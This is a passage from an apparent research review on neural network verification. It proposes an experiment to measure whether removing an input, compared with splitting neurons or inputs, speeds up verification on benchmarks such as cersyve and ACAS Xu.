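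Some tools use both kinds of splitting. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs in smaller networks, using heuristics such as ReCIPH, and neurons in larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once. Choosing which inputs to split prioritises some over others, but none of the 13 tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions removing an input.

### An experiment that would settle the question

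None of the studies described so far measures verification time before and after removing an input over the whole box. Backeman and colleagues time only queries about the difference network. Elboher and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues compare run times but keep all the inputs. Based on the theoretical counts, removing an input could make verification either faster or slower, so measurements are needed to find out which.

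Suitable networks already exist. The competition's cersyve benchmark contains controllers with two to six state variables, and its properties have to hold over the entire state space. The 45 ACAS Xu networks would add deeper examples with five inputs. Their properties compare several outputs, so each comparison would first need its own single-output network. For every query, the experiment would time four versions:

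- the original network,
- the original with its neurons split but all inputs kept, which computes the same function with more neurons,
- the upper network, with the input removed,
- the original with the input frozen and a slack added to the limit.

The first two differ only in the number of neurons, so comparing them would show how much more computation verification takes when the neurons double. Comparing the second with the third would show what removing the input gains or loses. The fourth would show whether the split is worthwhile. Each version should run on one verifier that splits inputs and one that splits neurons, because the counts above predict different results for the two.

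The recorded time has to include building the network and proving the slack. The competition's new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several copies of a network in one query, so engineers can now submit a query about an input's exact impact to any tool that supports the format. Dividing the time for this proof by the number of later queries would show how many properties engineers must check before freezing saves time overall.

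An evaluation should also vary the limits in the properties. If the limit is far above the network's maximum, even a loose bound proves the property, and the upper network looks effective. If the limit is close, the upper network produces a false alarm, and the measured time must include refinement or the return to the original network. Leaving out these queries would bias the results in favour of removal, just as comparing only queries that both methods solve can hide the failures of one.
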